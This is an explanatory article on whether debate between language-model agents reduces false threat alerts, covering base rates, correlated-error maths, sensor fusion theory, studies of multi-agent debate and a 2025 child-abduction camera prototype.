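# Debate between language-model agents as a check on false threat alerts

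## Threat alerts, false alarms and the two-agent check

An automated threat alert is a message that software sends to a person when a camera image or computer log matches a pattern that may mean danger. Most of these alerts are false alarms. Some recent systems try to filter out false alarms before anyone receives them, using language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. They split the work between two agents, each a model with its own instructions and sometimes its own tools. One agent describes what the camera or log shows, and the other judges whether the description amounts to a threat. The agents can read and contest each other's claims before the decision, which is called debate.

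A camera on a perimeter fence is a simple example of a threat-alert system. *Perimeter Intrusion Detection by Video Surveillance* (Lohani, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which the site's owner specifies the area to protect, the hours of protection and the kinds of object that count as intruders. When the software detects such an object moving inside the area, it sends a short clip to a security post, where an operator decides whether to send guards. For one of the UK Home Office's test scenarios, *The i-LIDS User Guide* (2011) defines the event that should raise an alarm as the presence of people in the strip between two security fences. The footage also contains foxes, rabbits, bats, wind-blown paper and the shadows of the fence. Some of the human intruders crawl or roll, so a low shape on the ground could be a person or something harmless.

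On a computer network, the watched boundary is often the sign-in page. Microsoft sells a service that raises an "impossible travel" alert when a user is active in two distant places in less time than the journey would take, which may mean that someone has stolen the password. *Detecting and Remediating Impossible Travel* (assafyatziv, 2022), a post on Microsoft's security blog, gives an innocent explanation: an employee is at home with a laptop that sends some traffic directly and some through a VPN (an encrypted relay) in another country, while the employee's phone switches between the home Wi-Fi and the mobile network.

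In that case the log is accurate and the rule works as designed, but nobody has stolen anything. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), whose *CORTEX* system sorts security alerts, call this a "benign positive" and distinguish it from alerts caused by a flawed rule or bad data. *False Positive*, from the US standards agency NIST, collects broader definitions, one of which covers any benign activity that a tool classifies as malicious. The broad sense is more useful for counting, since a call-out is wasted whatever caused it. The narrower labels matter for checking, because the two sign-in records don't show the VPN and someone has to look it up.

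### Why false alarms outnumber real ones

Suppose a camera system screens 10,000 clips, 10 of which show a real threat. It alerts on 90% of the threats and 10% of the harmless clips.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No threat | 999 | 8,991 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,008 | 8,992 | 10,000 |

The standard measures all come out of this table:

- **Base rate:** the share of all screened items that are real threats, here 0.1%.
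- **False positive (false alarm):** an alert raised when there is no threat. There are 999, and the false-positive rate is their share of the harmless clips, 10%.
- **False negative (miss):** a real threat for which no alert goes out, or whose alert someone dismisses. There is one.
- **Recall:** the share of real threats that produce an alert, 9 out of 10.
- **Precision:** the share of alerts that are real threats, 9 out of 1,008, or about 0.9%.
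- **F1:** the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It runs from 0 to 1 and is about 0.018 here.

The system classifies 90% of the clips correctly, yet more than 99% of its alerts are false. These figures are easy to confuse because people in computer security often say "false-positive rate" when they mean the share of alerts that are false. Wei and colleagues, for instance, cite an interview study of security analysts for rates near 99%. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 10%, meaning that it flags 10% of harmless cases, could produce that figure.

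Better recall hardly helps, since catching all ten threats would raise precision only to 1.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to about 8%. Axelsson (1999) worked this out for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. His example is a small installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving about ten records, which makes two intrusions among 100,000 events. Even a detector that misses nothing would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, the security officer would get 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. In the 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson adds that studies of power stations and factories suggest most operators stop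 trusting an alarm well before half its alerts are false.

The arithmetic still applies. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) estimated that most machine-learning detectors of its day raised about 1 false alarm per 100 harmless events, which would mean roughly a thousand false alarms a day in Axelsson's installation. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers had expected, which they attributed to the base rate. They chose to have human analysts sift the extra alerts rather than tighten the detector much further, since that would risk missing real attacks. According to Lohani and colleagues, designers of perimeter cameras also tend to accept extra alerts, because a missed intrusion counts as a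 major failure.

A drop in false alarms means little on its own, because a system that never alerts has no false alarms. F1 guards against this by combining precision and recall, but giving them equal weight is itself a choice. The Home Office used a weighted version that favours precision when an operator must respond at once and recall when someone will review the recordings later. In the guide's example, recall of 0.40 and precision of 0.80 give a weighted score of 0.59, compared with 0.53 under the ordinary formula.

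### The exchange, step by step

The describer turns images, video or logs into a written account. For pictures, it has to be a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The assessor reads the account and judges whether it shows a threat. Some designs add a judge, a third agent that decides after reading the claim and the challenge. *Real Time Child Abduction And Detection System* (Yashwanth, Royal and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype camera that uses all three. The steps below follow the same order, but the setting is the fence at two in the morning.

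1. **Description.** The describer receives five frames and writes that a low, dark shape is moving along the foot of the fence.
2. **Suspicion.** The assessor has only that sentence to go on. Intruders sometimes crawl, so it marks the clip as a possible intrusion.
3. **Question.** Before any alert goes out, the assessor sends a query back: how high does the shape reach against the fence posts, and does any frame show hands or legs?
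4. **Second look.** The describer processes the frames again with the query in its instructions. It reports that the shape reaches a quarter of the way up a post and that two frames show four legs and a thick tail.
5. **Decision.** The assessor withdraws its suspicion, or the judge reads both sides and rules, and the operator's screen stays blank. Had the second look turned up an arm or a ladder, the alert would have gone out on better grounds than before.

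The fourth step matters most. A one-sentence description omits nearly everything in the frames, and a pointed question can recover a visible detail that the description left out. This is not guaranteed, because the describer may simply reword its first sentence with more confidence, which gives the assessor no new evidence. With computer logs, the second look is usually a query to another database, such as checking whether an address belongs to a VPN or whether an employee has registered a particular phone.

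In this design, the debate cannot raise recall above 90%, because it starts only once the assessor suspects something. Of the 10,000 clips, 1,008 would reach the debate, including 999 false alarms and nine of the ten real threats. The debate can dismiss some of the false alarms, but it never considers the threat the assessor missed, and recall falls if it wrongly dismisses any of the other nine.

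### Voting, self-review and filtering

Three procedures that need less computation resemble debate closely enough that researchers can mistake them for it. In a vote, several models, or several runs of one model, answer without seeing one another's answers, and the system takes the majority answer. If three assessors vote on "a low, dark shape", their random errors may cancel out, but all three rely on the same poor description.

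In self-review, which researchers also call reflection, a model receives its own answer with an instruction to criticise it, and no second agent takes part. A two-agent check can be similar, since the describer and the assessor may run on the same underlying model and differ only in their instructions and inputs. If the describer sees the frames and the assessor does not, the assessor has something to ask about.

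A fixed second-stage filter applies the same tests to every alert. In Microsoft's handling of impossible travel alerts, as assafyatziv describes it, software compares each of the two visits with the user's habits and with signals such as a registered device, and suppresses the alert if both visits look normal. These suppressions, together with other changes such as ignoring failed logins, cut false positives by almost 75%, though the post gives no figure for real break-ins that went unreported as a result. Such a filter does bring in new evidence, but it cannot adapt its tests to the details of a case. A debate is therefore worth the extra resources only if it does better on cases where the telling detail is one that nobody programmed the filter to check.

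### Where debate between models came from

Debate between AI models began as a proposal for supervising AI. In *AI safety via debate*, written at OpenAI, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) worried that some tasks are too complicated for a person to judge the result directly. They proposed a game in which two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one who gave the most true and useful information. Because one agent's win is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim, which they treated as open to test, that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie.

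"AI Safety via Debate" supports its proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. A judge limited to quick checks can settle problems in the class NP by checking one agent's answer directly. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, which as far as anyone knows is a much larger class. The paper's one experiment was small. Two agents tried to convince an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and with six pixels the debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

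Each move in that game showed the judge a true piece of the image, and Irving and colleagues said explicitly that this was necessary. Two agents cannot usefully argue over whether a coin came up heads if nobody shows the coin. An assessor that reads only the describer's text is in a similar position. The 2018 game was also mainly a way of training agents, which could afterwards answer without debating, whereas an alert system runs a live debate on each suspicious item.

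Later work added cross-examination, in which one agent questions another about its evidence. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, so the copy cannot adapt its answers to anything that came up since. Researchers are still developing and disputing the proposal to use debate for supervision. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, sets out what researchers would have to establish before debate could support a claim that an AI system is safe, and lists the open problems. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) objects that cognitive biases compromise the method.

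Alert systems borrow a procedure closer to a second, more practical line of work. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) dropped the human judge and the contest. Several copies of a model answer a question separately. Each then reads the others' answers and revises its own, and after a few rounds they usually converge. With three copies of a ChatGPT-based model and two rounds, debate got 81.8% of arithmetic problems right, against 72.1% for self-review, 69.0% for a majority vote and 67.0% for a single answer. On school mathematics, debate beat the vote by four points, about the size of the stated error. On exam questions used to test factual accuracy, debate raised the score from 63.9% to 71.1%, but on these questions Du and colleagues compared it only with a single answer and self-review, so it is unclear how much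 of that gain a simple vote would have delivered.

They also noticed that the models were rather "agreeable", and that instructions which made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Between rounds, the only new information these agents received was one another's text. That can be enough in arithmetic, where the whole problem is on the page and a careful reader can find the mistake. But if an agent describes a shape at the foot of a fence and does not go back to the frames, a second round of reading will not establish whether the shape is a fox or a man.

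## What probability theory predicts when one agent checks another

Suppose the system sends an alert only when the assessor suspects a threat and a second agent agrees, so the second agent has a veto. A real debate is more complicated, since agents can ask questions and change their minds, but the effect of a veto is simple enough to calculate. It depends mostly on how often the two agents make the same mistake.

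### The second agent as a veto

Suppose each agent flags a share f of the harmless clips. For a harmless clip picked at random, let A be 1 if the first agent flags it and 0 if not, and let B be the same for the second agent. A and B each have mean f and variance f(1 − f). The correlation of the agents' errors, ρ, is the covariance of A and B divided by that variance. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always flag the same harmless clips.

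A false alarm now requires both agents to flag the clip, so its probability is the average of A × B. That equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance:

joint false-alarm rate = f² + ρf(1 − f)

The same steps work for real threats. If each agent has recall r, then:

joint recall = r² + ρr(1 − r)

In the example of 10,000 clips with ten threats, the first agent had a false-alarm rate of 10% and recall of 90%. Adding a second agent with the same rates gives these expected results:

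| Correlation of errors (ρ) | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 81% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 549 | 85.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 999 | 90% | 0.9% |

If the two agents' errors are unrelated, the veto removes 90% of false alarms. At a correlation of 0.5 it removes only 45%, because the only harmless clips the second agent receives are those the first has wrongly flagged, and it flags a share f + ρ(1 − f) = 55% of them. Testing the second agent on ordinary harmless clips, of which it clears 90%, would therefore greatly overstate how many false alarms it removes.

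The table uses the same correlation for threats and harmless clips, but the two can differ. If the agents make unrelated mistakes on harmless clips and catch exactly the same threats, the false-alarm rate is 1% and recall stays at 90%. If they instead make the same mistakes on harmless clips and miss threats independently, the veto removes no false alarms and recall drops to 81%. The correlation on harmless clips can also be slightly negative, if the second agent is especially accurate on clips the first misclassifies. At f = 0.10, a correlation of −0.11 would eliminate joint false alarms. Having the assessor ask about the weakest point in a description is an attempt to get roughly this effect.

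### Fewer false alarms at equal recall

A single agent can also cut its false alarms by requiring more evidence before it raises an alert, but it will then miss more threats. Signal detection theory distinguishes a detector's sensitivity, which is how well it tells threats from harmless cases, from its criterion, which is how much evidence it requires before it acts. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) reports that further training shifted the criterion of four language models from three developers with no significant change in their sensitivity. Debate could likewise shift a system's criterion, so that it raises fewer alerts without getting any better at recognising threats.

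The textbook version of the theory assumes that a detector scores every clip, and that the scores of threats and of harmless clips form two bell curves of equal width. For a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, the peaks are 2.56 standard deviations apart. Raising the detector's threshold lowers the false-alarm rate to 6.6% when recall falls to 85.5%, and to 4.6% when recall falls to 81%.

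With a correlation of 0.5, the veto leaves about 550 false alarms, while a single stricter agent with the same recall would leave about 660. The stricter agent would therefore achieve roughly three quarters of the veto's reduction in false alarms. If the agents' errors are unrelated, the veto leaves 100 false alarms and the stricter agent leaves about 460.

The comparison can also be made at 90% recall, by having both agents flag threats more readily until their joint recall returns to that level. Two agents with unrelated errors would then raise about 310 false alarms, compared with 999 for one agent, and their precision would be 2.8%. At a correlation of 0.5, they would raise about 810, with a precision of 1.1%, assuming that the correlation stays the same when the thresholds move. Much of the 7.5% precision in the table therefore came from missing more threats.

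Debate improves on a single agent only if it produces fewer false alarms at equal recall. A study cannot show this if it omits the change in recall or compares debate with a single agent whose threshold was not adjusted. Moving a threshold on the model's score is a cleaner way to match recall than changing the model's temperature, the setting for randomness in its answers. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that changing temperature altered both sensitivity and criterion.

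### What engineers learned from teams of sensors

Engineers faced a similar problem with radar and sonar, where several sensors each send a short report and someone has to combine them. Tenney and Sandell (1981), in *Detection with Distributed Sensors*, treated the sensors as a team testing one hypothesis. The best threshold for each sensor depends on the thresholds of the others, as Viswanathan and Varshney (1997) explain in their review, *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*. Even identical sensors sometimes do best with different thresholds.

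This is why both agents had to become more lenient in the calculation above. An assessor tuned to work alone is too strict once a second agent can veto its alerts. If any single agent can trigger an alert, each agent must instead become stricter. Chang, Cheng and colleagues built such teams in *Send Probabilities, Not Answers* (2026), using the same vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, for every camera. To keep the teams accurate, they had to raise the probability at which each agent answers yes from 0.97 with four cameras to 0.9999 with 32.

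Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best rule for combining yes-or-no reports from sensors with independent errors. The rule is a weighted sum, and each sensor's weight depends on its rates of false alarms and misses. The weights can be expressed as multipliers on the odds of a threat. Before any agent checks a clip, those odds are 1 to 999. A "yes" from an agent with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, which gives a probability of about 0.9%. A second independent "yes" multiplies them by 9 again and gives 7.5%, matching the table. A "no" from such an agent divides the odds by 9. If the second agent still had 90% recall but flagged half of all harmless clips, its "yes" would multiply the odds by only 1.8.

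A plain yes or no also discards useful information. Chang and colleagues point out that an agent says "yes" whether it puts the probability of a threat at 51% or 99%, so the rest of the team cannot tell a guess from a near-certainty. (They also forecast how false alarms grow with the number of cameras, using a model that allows for correlated mistakes.)

Viswanathan and Varshney show that two sensors in series, where the second receives the first's decision before making its own, can always do at least as well as two sensors that report separately to a central unit. The second sensor applies one threshold if the first reported a threat and another if it did not. This result seems to favour a chain of two agents, but the proof assumes that the second sensor has its own observation, which an assessor that reads only the describer's text lacks. As sensors are added, the chance of a miss also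 shrinks much more slowly in a long chain than in a large group reporting in parallel.

The review also describes parleying, an early procedure similar to debate. Each sensor sends its tentative decision to all the others, then reconsiders using its original observation and their latest decisions. The sensors repeat this until they agree. Viswanathan and Varshney say that extra communication of this kind improves performance.

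Most of these results assume that the sensors' observations are independent once the truth is fixed. Without that assumption, the best rules are generally too hard to compute. Kam, Zhu and Gray extended the weighted sum to correlated decisions in *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (1992), but their rule requires the correlations for every pair of sensors, every group of three, and so on. With ten real threats in 10,000 clips, an operator would struggle to estimate even the pairwise correlations.

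### What a text-only assessor cannot recover

Information theory limits what an assessor can do if it never sees the image. Mutual information, written I and measured in bits, is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The data-processing inequality covers any chain in which each step depends only on the step before. Here the chain runs from the truth (Y) to the image (X), the description (D) and the assessor's verdict (V):

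I(Y; V) ≤ I(Y; D) ≤ I(Y; X)

The verdict cannot carry more information about the truth than the description does. Suppose a fox and a crawling intruder are equally likely in a set of clips, and the describer writes "a low, dark shape" for both. The description then carries no information about which one is in the clip, so even the most capable assessor could only guess.

A question that makes the describer look at the frames again breaks this chain, because the reply then depends on the image itself. A reply about the legs that is right 90% of the time supplies about 0.53 bits, and lets the assessor be right 90% of the time instead of 50%. The image still limits what the assessor can learn, so no question will help if the clip is too dark to show any legs. Looking up an address in a list of VPN servers raises the limit, because it adds evidence that was not in the original log.

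These losses can be large in practice. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) found that chains of language-model calls in which each stage reads only the previous stage's output lost up to 40 accuracy points at the hand-offs. It also tested a remedy called re-grounding, which gives a later stage the original problem alongside the summary. In an alert system, that would mean showing the assessor the frames along with the description. The assessor could then notice what the describer left out, but both agents may misread a poor picture in the same way.

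*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies the inequality to debates with many rounds. If each new message depends only on the previous messages, the information the messages carry about the original evidence cannot increase, on average, from one round to the next. This condition fails when the evidence stays in the agents' instructions throughout the debate, because an agent can then reread it and find something it missed.

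The inequality also describes the best possible use of information, which real models do not achieve. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) argues that several agents passing messages cannot, in theory, beat one agent that makes perfect use of the whole input, but that a model may handle a long or cluttered input so badly that a well-designed group recovers more of the information. Debate over the same evidence can therefore help if the first agent read it poorly, which is more likely with thousands of log lines than with a one-sentence description.

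When a third agent acts as judge, how well it can judge depends on what it reads. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) uses the same inequality to prove that a judge who receives only the points on which the agents agree can do no better than one who receives everything, and does worse whenever the disagreements contain information about the truth that the agreed points lack. If a describer and an assessor had to submit a joint summary, they might leave out their dispute about the legs, which is the part the judge most needs.

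### More agents and correlated votes

Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem shows how adding agents can reduce errors. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority of a large enough group is almost certainly right. Three independent agents that are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority 97.2% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 90% of the time.

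Ladha (1992), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes*, showed that the theorem still holds when votes are somewhat correlated, as long as the average covariance between voters is small enough. *TRACE* (2026) applies this work to language models with a standard approximation, in which n agents with an average error correlation of ρ are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, two agents are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, ten are equivalent to 1.8, and no number of agents is equivalent to more than two. *TRACE* concludes that agreement between agents with correlated errors is weak evidence that they are right.

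### Whether debate alone improves accuracy

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that debate does not, on average, make each agent more accurate. Such an improvement would help even a small group. Their model treats an agent's belief as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent's chance of giving an answer equals that colour's share of the urn. In each round, every agent reads all the answers, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour to its urn for each answer.

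Suppose three identical agents each have an urn of ten balls, six of them in the colour of the correct answer. Each agent is right with probability 0.6, so on average 1.8 of the three answers are correct. One round adds three balls to each urn, which then holds an average of 7.8 correct balls out of 13, still 60%. In general, with S balls, n answers and a probability p of being right, the expected share is (pS + pn) ÷ (S + n), which equals p. In any one debate the share may rise to 9 out of 13 or fall to 6 out of 13, but on average it stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

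In this model, as more independent agents vote, the most likely answer becomes increasingly certain to win, even if each agent gives it less than half the time. Choi and colleagues conclude that nearly all the gain from debate comes from the vote that usually follows it.

They tested this with five agents on seven sets of questions, on subjects including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. The table gives average accuracy for debates in which every agent read all the others' answers.

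| Model | Single agent | Two-round debate | Five-round debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 76.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 62.0% | 69.3% | 67.6% | 72.4% |

Both models are small by the standards of late 2026. In a smaller test with three GPT-4 agents, the scores for debate and voting were within about 1.5 points of each other on all four question sets. Debate had a small advantage in some cases, such as the medical questions with the Qwen model.

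The experiments also cast doubt on the advantage over voting that Du and colleagues had found in school mathematics. To score such a test, software must extract the final answer from each agent's text. When Choi and colleagues used the earlier extraction method with the Qwen model, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they told the agents to state their answers in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%.

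The data fit the theory less closely than Choi and colleagues suggest. They describe the average accuracy of individual agents as essentially flat over five rounds. That was true on most of the tests, but on formal logic the Qwen agents' accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. A martingale predicts no such drift, so something in those debates was moving agents towards wrong answers.

### When agents hold different evidence

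The proof relies on assumptions that an alert system may not meet. Each agent's belief must equal the average belief of the agents it hears from, which holds if all agents start out identical and hear everyone. The proof also assumes that agents count answers without weighing the arguments for them, and that no agent gets new evidence between rounds.

A describer that has seen the frames and an assessor that has not start with different chances of being right. If the describer's chance is 90% and the assessor's is 50%, and each has an urn of ten balls, the expected figures after one round are about 87% and 53%. The assessor gains exactly what the describer loses, so their average stays at 70%. Choi and colleagues prove more generally that a group's combined belief stays level if all the urns are the same size and every agent hears every other. Only the assessor's verdict counts in an alert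 system, so the exchange would help a little, but adopting the describer's verdict would help much more.

Different evidence is therefore not enough if agents exchange only their conclusions. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) had agents exchange their evidence as well. Three agents running on gpt-5.4-mini forecast 250 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. For each question, all three received the same half of the documents, and each received a separate share of the rest. They then exchanged arguments, along with the full text of any document they cited.

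Li and colleagues measured errors with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Agents with the evidence divided among them scored 0.165. Agents that all had the same documents and held a standard debate scored 0.182, slightly worse than the 0.178 from forecasting the base rate for every question. After one round of discussion, the disagreement between agents with the same evidence had shrunk by about three quarters, and their errors had become almost perfectly correlated.

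This supports the idea that evidence matters more than discussion, but two details weaken it. When agents with identical documents exchanged arguments and citations but not probability estimates, their score also improved to 0.165. Dividing the evidence still gave a significant advantage over that version on a second set of 231 questions, scoring 0.221 against 0.243. When the agents with divided evidence skipped the discussion and the system averaged their forecasts, they scored 0.170, which was not significantly worse than with discussion, so much of the benefit came from having three partly independent readings.

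Li and colleagues also derive the correlation between two agents' errors when the agents share evidence. If a share s of each agent's error comes from common documents and the rest from private ones, and both sources are equally noisy, the correlation is s² ÷ (s² + (1 − s)²). At s = 0.5, the correlation is 0.5. If the same correlation held for yes-or-no verdicts, the two agents would fall in the middle row of the veto table, where most of the benefit is already lost. Agents built on the same model would probably do worse, since they also share its weaknesses. Li and colleagues cite measurements showing that errors are substantially correlated even between different models.

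Other researchers have looked for conditions under which debate does better than Choi and colleagues' model allows. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected accuracy rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a step in which each agent privately criticises what it has read, and accuracy rises if that criticism tends to favour the truth. Hu and colleagues (2025) proved, under different assumptions, that a debate can be more accurate than the initial vote, and *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) treats their result and the martingale as complementary. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports debates that departed from the martingale, and its results suggest that the supply of good initial answers limits how much debate can help.

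In all of these cases, something has to favour the true answer over the false one, and at the fence a second look at the frames can do that. If a fox and an intruder are equally likely and the describer's reply about the legs is right 90% of the time, the assessor's expected belief in the truth rises from 50% to 82%. Choi and colleagues' model has no such step, so their theorem does not apply when the describer examines the frames again. It comes much closer to applying when the describer only repeats its first answer. The 90% figure also assumes that the second look's errors are independent of the first's. A describer that mistakes the fence's shadow for legs may well do so twice, and the assessor would then become more confident in a wrong answer.

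## A first prototype: the child-abduction camera of 2025

In August 2025, Yashwanth and colleagues at PES University in Bangalore published a design for a camera that watches for child abductions. Its three agents are a describer, an assessor and a judge, and the first two discuss any suspicious scene before an alert goes out. The test was small, but the team described the camera's mistakes in enough detail for readers to consider whether a second look at the images could have prevented them.

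### How the camera works

A webcam connected to a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, captures one image a second. Software cleans up the images and groups them in batches of five. The describer, which the team calls the Image Analyzer, then writes a caption for each image, noting people, vehicles, actions such as holding hands and, where there are cues, emotions. The team suggests using a vision-language model such as GPT-4o-mini, which was released in July 2024. OpenAI will shut that model down in January 2027, and a camera built today would probably produce better captions with a newer one.

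The assessor, or Situation Analyzer, reads the captions in order and looks for signs of an abduction, such as an unfamiliar adult suddenly appearing beside a child. If it flags a possible abduction, it sends its concerns to the describer with a request for more visual detail. The describer replies with further observations or a different interpretation. The judge, called the Decision Agent, weighs both agents' conclusions and decides whether to raise an alert, giving its confidence and reasons. The system sends the alert to a phone by text message or WhatsApp, with the time, place, a summary and images of the scene.

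As in the fence example, the discussion can withdraw an alert but cannot add one for a child whom the assessor never thought was in danger. It is less clear whether the discussion brings in new evidence. Yashwanth and colleagues mention "additional visual analysis", which suggests that the describer opens the images again, but also an "alternative interpretation", which it could give without reopening them. They built the camera with CrewAI, a software framework for teams of agents. In the standard method described in CrewAI's *Collaboration*, one agent questions another through a tool that passes on only text: the question, some context and the recipient's name. If the camera used this method, the describer would need its own way to reopen the images, and the team does not say whether it had one.

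Captioning a batch of five images takes about four seconds, while a discussion adds only one or two seconds. If the describer handles images one at a time, these timings suggest that it could re-examine one or two during a discussion, but not all five.

### The test

The team played prerecorded videos on a laptop and pointed the webcam at the screen. In the staged abductions, strangers led children away, children showed distress, or someone removed a child quickly. The ordinary scenes included children playing alone or walking with their parents. The team also chose harmless scenes likely to cause false alarms, such as siblings interacting, children running to parents outside the frame, and adults helping lost children.

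| | Result | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abductions detected | 9 of 10 | 90% | 60–98% |
| False alarms on harmless scenes | 2 of 20 | 10% | 3–30% |

The intervals, calculated here with Wilson's method, show which true rates are reasonably compatible with so few scenes. A full cycle took about seven seconds on average, or eight to nine with a discussion. A new batch of images is ready every five seconds, so the camera must process several batches at once to keep up.

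In the test, nine of the 11 alerts were real, a precision of 82%. That figure depends on the team's decision to make one scene in three an abduction. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) explains that a study of a medical test cannot measure precision directly if the investigators set the ratio of positive to negative cases. The camera's detection and false-alarm rates happen to match those of the imaginary camera discussed earlier, which had a precision of 0.9% when one clip in 1,000 showed a threat.

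Real abductions are rarer still. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) tracked 16,122 attempted abductions by strangers between 2005 and 2024, or about 800 a year nationwide, according to its *Analysis of Attempted Abduction Trends* (2025). Police do not have to report attempts to NCMEC, so the true number is probably higher, but a single camera could run for years without recording one. NCMEC's *Non-family Abductions & Attempts* puts abductions by people outside the family at only 1% of missing-child cases. At the measured false-alert rate, a playground camera that watched 200 harmless scenes a day would raise about 20 false alerts a day, and the interval around that rate gives a range of 6 to 60.

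The choice of scenes could also have biased the two measured rates, in either direction. Medical studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately tend to compare very sick patients with very healthy ones. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of 184 studies in which this design overstated a test's performance about threefold. Staged abductions with visible distress may also be easy to recognise. But the team deliberately included kinds of harmless scenes that are difficult to judge, and both false alarms came from those kinds. The team did not report how many of the 20 harmless scenes were difficult. If there were six, for example, the camera misjudged a third of those and none of the ordinary ones.

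### Could a second look have prevented the errors?

One false alarm involved a child walking with an older sibling, who began to guide the child assertively. The agents discussed the scene, but the alert still went out. A closer look might have shown that the older sibling was a teenager or that the child was not really pulling away, but it could not have shown that the two were related. Yashwanth and colleagues acknowledge that relationships are hard to judge from images alone.

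Newer models are also unreliable at telling whether two people know each other. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models and people on this task using 20-second clips of 96 pairs in conversation. The best video model, a version of Google's Gemini Flash, was right 66.7% of the time, and the majority vote of a human panel was right 71.9% of the time. The model correctly identified 91.7% of the pairs who were strangers but only 41.7% of the pairs who knew each other. A camera with the same tendency would often mistake siblings for strangers. The best model working from sound alone also scored 66.7%, so seeing the pair did not raise the top score. The clips showed studio conversations rather than street scenes with children, but they gave the models 20 seconds of sound and video, while the prototype works from five silent images.

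The team suggests checking faces against a database. That would add evidence from outside the picture, but it would clear only relatives already in the database.

In the other false alarm, an adult was helping a lost child, and the camera misread the child's initial hesitation. The child did hesitate, so a second look at the same images would have confirmed the observation that caused the alarm. A leading question from the assessor could make this worse by drawing out agreement. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) found that GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% on questions about unusual images when it also received a false statement about them, and 84.2% when it described each image before seeing the statement, though the effect varied widely between models.

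Later images might have settled the case if they showed the adult taking the child to a help desk or a parent. Until then, a helpful stranger and a kidnapper can look the same. A report from the parents or a call from shop staff would be more useful than more discussion of the child's posture.

In the missed abduction, the child appeared comfortable. Yashwanth and colleagues do not state whether the agents discussed it. If the assessor never flagged the scene as suspicious, there was no discussion, and the remedy is a more sensitive assessor or discussion of some scenes that look harmless. If the assessor did flag it, the discussion may have led the system to drop a correct suspicion, in which case the system should require stronger evidence before withdrawing an alert.

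Calm victims are not unusual. NCMEC analysed 8,015 attempted abductions and related incidents involving strangers from 2005 to 2014. Offenders used only verbal ploys against 25% of the children and only force against another 25%. Ploys were the main approach with children aged about 6 to 13, and included offers of a ride or sweets and requests for help finding a pet. A camera without audio cannot record what the offender says. A second look would have confirmed that the child seemed comfortable, which was true but misleading. It might also have shown a waiting car, but parents collect children by car every day, so the system would still need to know whether this adult had permission.

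Better captions might have helped slightly, but in all three cases the missing fact was who the adult or older child was, or what that person intended.

### Did the discussion reduce false alarms?

Yashwanth and colleagues write that the discussion "significantly reduces false positives" and improves accuracy, and that the design detects more than traditional single-model systems. They report no test of the camera with the discussion switched off, no test of a single model and no count of alerts that the agents withdrew. They quote one alert in which the describer "confirmed signs of distress", and they recount a successful detection and the false alarm about the sibling. The alert stood in every exchange they describe, so they give no example of the discussion preventing a false alarm.

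If the discussion can only withdraw alerts, the same camera without it would have detected at least nine abductions and raised at least two false alarms. The results are consistent with anywhere from two to 12 false alarms without discussion, so the discussion may have prevented none or as many as ten.

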